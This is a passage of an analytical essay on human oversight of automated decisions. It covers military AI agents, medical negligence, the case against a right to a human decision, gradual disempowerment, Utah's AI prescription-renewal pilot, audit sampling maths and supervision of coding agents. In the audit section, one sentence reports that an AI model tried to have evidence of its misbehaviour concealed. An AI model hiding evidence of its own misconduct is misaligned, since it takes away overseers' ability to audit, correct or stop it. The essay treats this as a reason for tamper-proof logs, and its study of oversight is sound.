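- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
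- Tracing: it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system.

A system can meet both conditions without a person reviewing each decision. The insulin system follows the targets and limits that clinicians set, and people can trace a bad dose back to those clinicians or to the company that built the software. In the McCain collision, by contrast, the person who took the blame was poorly matched to the cause.

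Greater accuracy helps with tracking, because a system that misreads its surroundings can't respond to the facts, but it does nothing for tracing. One could argue that rarer accidents are worth some loss of accountability, and that a company could pay for any harm, whoever was at fault. Such compensation would remove one reason for having a reviewer, but somebody would still need the power to change a system that kept causing harm.

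AI agents make tracing harder. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) imagines a commander who tells an agent that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asks it to find out which. The agent decides which sensors to use, which of several conflicting reports to believe, and when it has enough evidence. The commander then approves or rejects its recommendation, but the agent has already made most of the judgments behind it. Davidovic concludes that militaries can't justifiably use such agents to combine intelligence or manage battles where lives are at stake, at least for the foreseeable future.

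Commanders have always relied on staff officers who filter what they see, so the problem is partly old. But a commander can question those officers afterwards, and a court can hold them responsible for what they left out. A commander might be able to question an AI agent through its logs, if the logs are complete and accurate, but a court could hold only the people who built or deployed the agent responsible.

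### Whether a doctor may reject better advice

Medicine raises the question of responsibility in a more familiar form. Berz argues that under English law, a doctor isn't negligent just because she doesn't follow the advice of an AI that is right more often than she is.

Courts judge doctors by a test from the 1957 case *Bolam*. A doctor isn't negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. In *Bolitho*, a 1997 case, the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Negligence depends on whether the doctor's decision was reasonable, so she can be wrong without being negligent. Berz argues that an AI's average accuracy can't determine what is reasonable for a doctor who is treating one patient and can't see how the AI reached its answer.

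Suppose one patient in 20 has a condition that was rare in an AI's training data. The AI is right about 70% of these patients and 95% of the others, while a doctor is right about 85% of each group. The AI's overall accuracy is nearly 94%, well above the doctor's, but the doctor would do better with the first group by trusting her own judgment. To trust herself for only those patients, she needs to know who they are.

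Berz therefore thinks there should be a duty to use or follow an AI only if an institution has endorsed the system and doctors have information about how it performs in general and some means of interpreting each answer. If a hospital can't explain a harmful decision because it failed to keep records, a court may hold that against it.

Others expect accuracy to matter more. Froomkin and colleagues, whom Berz quotes, wrote in 2019 that malpractice law would require machines in some areas of diagnosis once they were demonstrably better. *Bolitho* supports this view to some extent, since a court has already faulted a decision not to refer a patient for available tests when there was a small chance of serious harm. If official guidelines came to recommend an AI, a doctor who ignored it would need a good explanation. Accuracy can reduce a doctor's freedom to disagree, but only after other people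 have examined the evidence and endorsed the system. Until then, some patients will be worse off because their doctors lawfully rejected good advice.

### The case against a right to a human decision

Governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed a right to have people decide or review important cases, according to *The right to human decision*. Huq doubts that anyone should have such a right in general. He considers decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as welfare and bail decisions, and rejects four grounds for the right. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* calls his analysis the most significant on the question, even though the technology has changed dramatically since 2020.

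The first ground for human oversight is accuracy, but the machine may be more accurate than a person. Letting people appeal to a human can also add errors, depending on who appeals. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that grades students. If most appeals come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks, and human officials give in to some of them, the grades become less accurate overall.

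People may also want to take part in the decision and hear the reasons for it. Huq replies that human minds are opaque too. He points out that people always play some part in a machine's decision, because they design the system and choose its data, so the dispute is about when they should be involved.

A third ground for human oversight is that machines assess people using statistics about others. Suppose that a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now, and a friend walking past sees that it is. If the screen had been another colour, only the friend's belief would have been different. Punishing people on statistical evidence like the owner's deters nobody, because the punishment doesn't depend on what they did.

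Huq answers that deterrence is the state's interest, that human officials also rely on generalisations, and that governments mostly use these systems to make predictions, not to establish guilt. The deterrence point is weak because a defendant has an obvious interest in being punished only for what he did. The other two points are stronger, and would allow machines to help choose which tax returns to audit while leaving verdicts to juries.

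The last ground for human oversight is that it might limit concentrated power. Huq shares the worry that machine learning will strengthen governments and large companies, which have the data and the computers. But he thinks it would take "heroic assumptions" to expect scattered individuals to correct that by demanding a human decision. He bases this on half a century of procedural rights for criminal defendants, which the state has easily found ways around. He would rather break up concentrations of power directly.

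Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human decision. Besides making forecasts that match how often things happen, the system should meet common industry standards, avoid flawed training data and respect due process, privacy and equality. Somebody has to check all this and order changes, so Huq is arguing for audits of whole systems instead of reviews of individual cases. His proposal would do less for people like Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. People like her need a way to complain even if a system is rarely wrong, and its operators could record the outcomes to see whether appeals remove more errors than they add.

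Huq also excludes decisions that need ethical judgment and those with nothing suitable to predict. He sees value in leaving some of the law's aims open so they can change over time, but thinks a political system can provide for this without having a person decide each case. He and the defenders of steering largely agree on this point.

### When institutions no longer need people

Another argument for human participation doesn't depend on the quality of individual decisions. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep influence over institutions partly because institutions need them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. These people can strike, resign, refuse an order or spend their money elsewhere. If AI did their work, that influence could fade even without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough,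 and the paper argues that this could lead to an existential catastrophe.

This argument is a problem for anyone who uses accuracy to justify replacing people one job at a time. A ministry might replace its tax inspectors, then its case workers and then its police analysts, each time with good evidence that the AI made fewer mistakes. No trial of a single replacement would measure what citizens lost once the ministry could run without people.

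*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios like this one assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. It may not, because people without wages buy less, which could cut the revenue that pays for AI, and they can vote for limits while their votes still count. Much would depend on timing, since people who wait until they have lost their jobs will have less bargaining power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a version in which displaced workers can no longer afford basic needs, and places much of the remedy in managing how society adopts AI and in meeting those needs. An income from the state would keep people fed, but it wouldn't restore the bargaining power they had when they could withhold their labor.

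History also suggests that being needed does not guarantee influence and is not always necessary for it. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved people but gave them no say. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence because they vote. Many political scientists think oil money helps autocrats survive by freeing them from having to tax their citizens, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently outlast the conditions that helped create them, though no country has yet tested this with machines doing nearly all of its work.

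Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, keeping a person in every process would be a poor remedy. An employer who pays a reviewer only because the law requires it doesn't need her work, so threatening to quit gives her no leverage. Any influence she has comes from her legal power to say no. How much that power can restrain a government depends on the job. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd can bring a government down, but a radiologist who refuses to sign off a scan does little to restrain one. The argument is therefore much stronger against replacing soldiers and police than against replacing the second reader of a mammogram, even if the AI is equally accurate at both jobs.

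## Reviewing each decision or auditing the whole system

Having a radiologist re-read every scan is only one way for a hospital to oversee an AI, and evidence that such reviewers lower the AI's score is of little use in judging the others. The hospital could drop the second readings and still count missed tumours, examine a sample of scans each month, and withdraw the software if its results got worse. Experiments on human-AI combinations have hardly ever tested arrangements like this, so they can't show that such arrangements fail.

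Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, accepts most of the evidence against human reviewers but argues for more oversight of a different kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. Some ban fully automated decisions, some require that staff be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm, because a human reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look safe and gives the agency and the vendor someone else to blame.

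He proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. It would also need evidence that any planned human review, such as having a caseworker check every result, will work, just as it would for a claim about accuracy. The public would then examine the justification and evidence, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

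This approach puts the burden of proof in the right place, but good evidence about reviewers requires trials, and people remain subject to the old system while the trials run. A system can also get worse after it is approved and launched, so somebody would have to keep checking it.

Nicholson Price, who co-wrote "Humans in the Loop", makes a related argument about medicine. Clinics with few specialists have the most to gain from medical AI, but their doctors are the least able to tell when it is wrong. Developers mostly train these systems on patients from large academic hospitals, so errors may also be more common at these clinics. Price therefore wants to rely less on individual clinicians. In *Distributed Governance of Medical AI* (2022), he argues that the hospitals and clinics that use the software should evaluate it themselves, with public help for those that lack the staff or the data.

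### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying to move from reviewing each decision to auditing the system, and has published much of the paperwork. In Utah, the start-up Doctronic runs an AI that renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants and contraceptives. Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle or label, and answer questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs. The system checks a national record of prescriptions, then either renews the medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

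Utah normally requires a licensed prescriber for this work, but the state's AI office and licensing division agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic for 12 months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of review.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | When |
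|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision | Afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Only phase 1 is per-case review. Phase 2 takes physicians about as much time per patient, but it is already an audit because the patient may have taken the pills before a physician reviews the case.

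Other accounts of the phases differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will check only 10% of cases in the second phase and random samples in the third. If so, the state has dropped the step in which physicians check every decision afterward. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the first 250 are prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would add up to far more than 250 patients.

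### The licensing board's objection

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, and that patients who keep refilling without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

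The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role is advisory. The state offered to share data and consult the board on future pilots.

The reply was a good one for phase 1, but it did less to address the board's main worry, which was what would happen after physicians stopped approving each renewal. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, also objected at the time to renewals without a physician's review.

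The two sides also compared the AI with different baselines. The board described how doctors should renew prescriptions, while a 6 May memorandum by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) described how they often do it, with a covering clinician working through a queue of requests and looking only briefly at recent laboratory results. Utah pharmacists may already supply up to 30 days of many medicines in an emergency without asking the prescriber. But the office concedes that up-to-date records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. Nobody seems to know how often ordinary renewals are wrong. The state could find out by mixing some of them, unlabelled, into the cases that the pilot's physicians review.

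### The first five months

The state published results in May, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and passed the other 28 to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the rest. After a second physician reviewed those, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

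Physicians agreed with 69% of the AI's decisions to pass a case on and called the other 31% overly cautious. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Utah welcomed this caution in a new system. Overall, the first physician agreed with the AI on about 85% of requests.

The 97% figure overstates the system's accuracy. Only disputed renewals went to a second physician, so a second opinion could raise the approval rate but never lower it. If both physicians had decided by tossing a coin, the approval rate would still have been 75%. The 91% figure is more informative, though it may understate the system's accuracy, because physicians also disagree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed among themselves.

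Which of the two figures is used could determine how much oversight a system gets. In October 2026 Utah announced three more medical pilots, including one in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Nolla's AI must match the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time before the state allows lighter review. Under that rule, Doctronic's system would fail if judged against the first physician's opinion but pass if judged against the better of two.

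Agreement with a physician also does not measure how patients fared. The physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, just as the academic physicians in Nigeria rated care plans from notes. If a patient never mentioned feeling dizzy when standing up, neither the AI nor the physician would know that the blood pressure pills might be too strong.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. The state plans to measure most outcomes in later phases.

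The AI might compare better with doctors on patient outcomes than its rate of agreement with them suggests. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from the difficulty of getting the prescription. A renewal that takes minutes could prevent harm that an agreement rate doesn't measure. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a check-up, so quick renewals could also cause harm. Randomly assigning patients to renew through the AI or in the usual way, then comparing their outcomes, would capture both effects.

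By August 2026, seven months in, the pilot was still in phase 1. If the contract's count still applies, the system had handled fewer than 250 patients by then, unless the state was holding it back for other reasons. The pilot was still going in early November, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), though the state had dropped two drugs from the list. (The state's slides mention one.)

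### What a clean sample proves

If physicians review all 250 patients in phase 1 and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1.2%, or one in every 83 patients. If the true rate is p, the chance of 250 clean cases in a row is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives a quick estimate of the error rate at which this chance is 5%.

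| Clean cases in a row | Highest error rate still plausible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (phases 1 and 2) | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

These bounds assume that the reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only half, the plausible rate doubles. The bounds also assume that later patients resemble earlier ones, but early users of a medical app may be younger or more careful than the people who follow.

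The system must also stay the same. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that physicians have called many of its escalations too cautious. The change may well be an improvement, but clean cases from the earlier version are weak evidence about one that approves more. Michelle Mello, the Stanford legal scholar, has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a system after people have accepted it and the changes get less scrutiny than the original.

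Nolla must also catch every "hard stop", meaning a patient for whom the drug is unsuitable and whom the AI should send to a physician. HealthDay reports that physicians will check the first 100 patients before their prescriptions go out. If five of those patients have a hard stop and the AI misses 20% of such patients on average, it has a 33% chance of catching all five. Developers could instead test the system on invented patients with known hard stops, which would give stronger evidence before any real patient is at risk.

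Random sampling has a similar weakness. Suppose the AI makes 10,000 decisions, ten of them harmful, and reviewers check a random 10%. Each harmful decision has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all ten are left out is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

| Harmful decisions in 10,000 | Chance that a 5% sample includes at least one | Chance that a 10% sample includes at least one |
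|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 30 | 79% | 96% |
| 100 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Finding one harmful decision in a sample does not correct the others. If auditors check 10% of decisions, an average of ten harmful ones take effect by the time they find the first, and if they check 5%, the average is 20. Reviewing the sample monthly can delay detection by up to another month.

Purely random samples waste much of the reviewers' effort on easy cases. An auditor could review 2% of the renewals for allergy pills and half of those for blood thinners with about the same effort as reviewing 10% of all renewals. The auditor still needs to check some of the supposedly easy cases at random, because they may have misjudged which ones are easy.

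### One-off errors and repeated errors

Which form of oversight is better depends heavily on whether errors share a cause. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 renewals a month and wrongly approves 100 of them, and physicians catch half of the errors they review. Under per-case review, physicians check every renewal before it goes out. Under an audit, they check a random 10% at the end of each month, and developers promptly fix the cause of any error the physicians catch.

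| | Patients harmed in a year under per-case review | Patients harmed in a year under a 10% audit |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 errors come from one mistaken rule | 600 | About 100 |
| Each error has a different cause | 600 | About 1,200 |

In the first row, the reviewers stop 50 bad renewals each month but do not correct the rule, so the other 50 patients are harmed every month. The audit is almost certain to find the mistake in the first month, and no more patients are harmed after that. In the second row, fixing one error doesn't prevent the next, so the audit protects hardly anyone.

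If the reviewers also recorded their objections and somebody looked for patterns, per-case review would limit the harm in the first row to about 50 patients. Most of the difference therefore comes from whether anyone adds up the errors, which per-case review allows but doesn't require. Every copy of the software follows the same rules, so its errors are more likely to share a cause than those of many separate doctors. This makes audits more useful for AI than they were for people.

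A person approving one renewal at a time couldn't have made some of Utah's changes. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards objected to particular drugs on the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. A physician could have rejected every request for flecainide without getting it off the list. In its May memorandum, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the drug, requiring bleeding checks before every renewal of certain blood thinners, and requiring physician visits for long-term users of prednisone. The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at the greater of $200 or six months' fees.

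Per-case review also costs much more. If a physician takes three minutes over each renewal, at $150 an hour, each review costs $7.50. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, which would pay for about 96 seconds of the physician's time. A company that has to review every case at this price would lose money or hurry its reviewers, and hurried reviewers probably catch fewer errors.

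| | Per-case review | System-level audit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Every decision waits for a person | Decisions take effect at once, but corrections come late |
| Cost | Grows with the number of decisions | Depends on the size of the sample |
| Rare errors | Has a chance to catch each one | Small samples usually miss them |
| Errors repeated across many cases | Reviewers may correct them one by one and never see the pattern | Strong, if someone can change the system |
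| Irreversible harm | Can prevent it | Can prevent only its repetition |
| Individual redress | Helps only if the reviewer notices the mistake | None for the person harmed, without a separate way to complain |

The risk of irreversible harm is the best reason to keep some per-case review. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that acne creams carry little risk because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A patient can stop using the cream, so a bad prescription discovered a week later does limited damage. But an unsuitable heart drug may kill the patient before a monthly review catches the mistake.

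Neither form of oversight gives patients a good way to get a wrong decision corrected. A patient whom the AI wrongly refuses needs someone to hear the complaint, whether or not the case is in an audit sample. Doctronic's contract lets patients ask for a physician at any point, lets pharmacists send a renewal back, and requires the company to tell users how to complain to the state. These routes cost little to run because only people with a problem use them, but they miss patients who don't know that anything is wrong.

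### People who supervise agents

A coding agent may ask its user's permission dozens of times in an afternoon, such as before it edits a file or runs a command. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic studied how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In the terms used for other AI systems, they moved from being in the loop, where they approved each action, toward being on the loop, where they monitored the agent and stepped in when needed.

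We can't tell from the study whether the later style catches more mistakes. The people who kept using the agent may have been those with suitable tasks, and users may have interrupted it only because they thought of something else. But the study does show that people who are free to choose often stop approving each step once they know the tool.

One explanation is fatigue. Anthropic has also reported that Claude Code users approve about 93% of its permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests, because 93% of them may have been fine. But if an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, its user will see a harmful request about once every five days, among hundreds of harmless ones, and people's attention tends to fail at this kind of task.

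A related complaint is that carefully reviewing a general-purpose AI's output takes as much time as the AI saves. Suppose a report takes an analyst two hours to write. An AI drafts it in a minute, but the analyst needs an hour and a half to check every claim and has to rewrite one draft in four from scratch. The average time is then 1.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 2 hours, the same as without the AI.

The complaint is right about work that is as hard to check as to do, such as a summary of 40 documents that may have missed an important one, but not about work that is quick to check. METR's reviewers, for example, needed only about a third of the original programmers' time to repair a coding solution that had passed its tests. If the analyst's firm checked one report in ten and accepted the rest, the average time per report would fall to about 12 minutes. But a fairly large share of the reports it accepted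 would be bad, since a quarter of those checked need rewriting. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the reports are for.

People can also require approval only for the steps that matter most. In Anthropic's study, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 200 actions a day would need approval for one or two of them. This keeps a human veto over irreversible actions, where audits are weakest, and a user is more likely to read two requests a day than 200.

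It is hard to tell which actions are irreversible. Deleting a file is reversible if a backup exists, and an agent may be wrong about whether one exists. Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Suppose an agent copies a customer list, compresses it and uploads it to a public folder. An auditor who samples 10% of individual actions at random has a one in 1,000 chance of seeing all three. Auditors of agents should therefore sample whole runs, from the instruction to the result.

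### What an audit needs

Dropping the review of each decision makes sense only if the audit that replaces it can find errors and correct them. Auditors need at least records of the decisions, data on their outcomes and the power to stop the system.

Doctronic's contract requires it to log every decision point and report monthly how many renewals the AI approved and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. An agent's log should include every action and what the agent had seen at that point. The agent must not be able to edit the log, because GPT-5.6 Sol has tried to have evidence of its misbehaviour concealed.

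Someone independent should also check the records. Doctronic's own physicians produced the first results, and the company uses a language model to judge all of its patient interactions. When the *JAMA Health Forum* article appeared in March, no independent evaluation was planned. The state has since started one. In October it also announced a network of outside evaluators, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The criticism may therefore have had some effect.

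Data on outcomes are harder to get. An auditor who has only the AI's notes and a physician's opinion of them can find departures from normal practice but not errors that the AI and the physician share. Pharmacy and hospital records could show whether patients kept taking their medicine and whether they were admitted. As with the hospital models, withholding the system from a randomly chosen group of patients would show what would have happened without it. Much of an agent's work has no recorded outcome to check against, so an auditor can establish whether the agent broke a rule or exceeded its authority but often not whether it did the job well.

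The last requirement is the power to change or stop the system, and the will to use it. Utah's AI office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. But in April, the people who wanted to stop the pilot had only an advisory role, and the office that could stop it had also approved it. This suggests that the decision to stop should not rest only with the people who decided to start. The office was not necessarily wrong, since no one had reported serious harm and physicians were still approving every renewal. Nolla was the first company to meet the licensing board before launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its prescription reviews.

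The power to stop a system also weakens as people come to depend on it. If thousands of patients renewed their heart medicine through Doctronic and had no doctor, switching it off overnight could do more harm than the fault that prompted the shutdown. An operator needs a fallback, such as physicians who can take over the queue for a few weeks, and has to pay for it even while the system is working well.

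### Where current rules stand

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. The oversight should be in proportion to the risk and to how independently the system acts. For most systems, someone who watches and can intervene may be enough, so the article does not generally require a person to review each decision. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, so they do not apply yet.

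Green's objection applies to Article 14, because telling overseers about automation bias doesn't show that they can resist it. The power to stop the system is a stronger part of the article, since it doesn't depend on anyone catching individual mistakes.

California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone is closer to per-case review. A manager could approve the AI's list of names without reading it, which would satisfy a ban on AI-only decisions but do little to protect the worker. Still, per-case review suits firing better than it suits renewing allergy pills. Losing a job is hard to undo, and the worker is owed reasons. The employer also never learns how a fired worker would have performed, so an audit would lack the data to judge these decisions.

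Illinois takes the opposite approach and will require audits from 2028. The audits' value will depend on whether auditors can see complete records and actual outcomes, and on whether anyone must act on the findings.

Companies in Utah's pilots start with review of every case and are allowed lighter checks as evidence comes in, which is close to Green's demand that an agency prove its form of oversight works. But the conditions Nolla has to meet test only whether the AI matches physicians and catches unsuitable patients. The state would also need to know whether the physicians' review was preventing harm before ending that review. It could find out by having physicians assess patients without seeing the AI's answer, then following up the patients on whom the physician and the AI disagreed.
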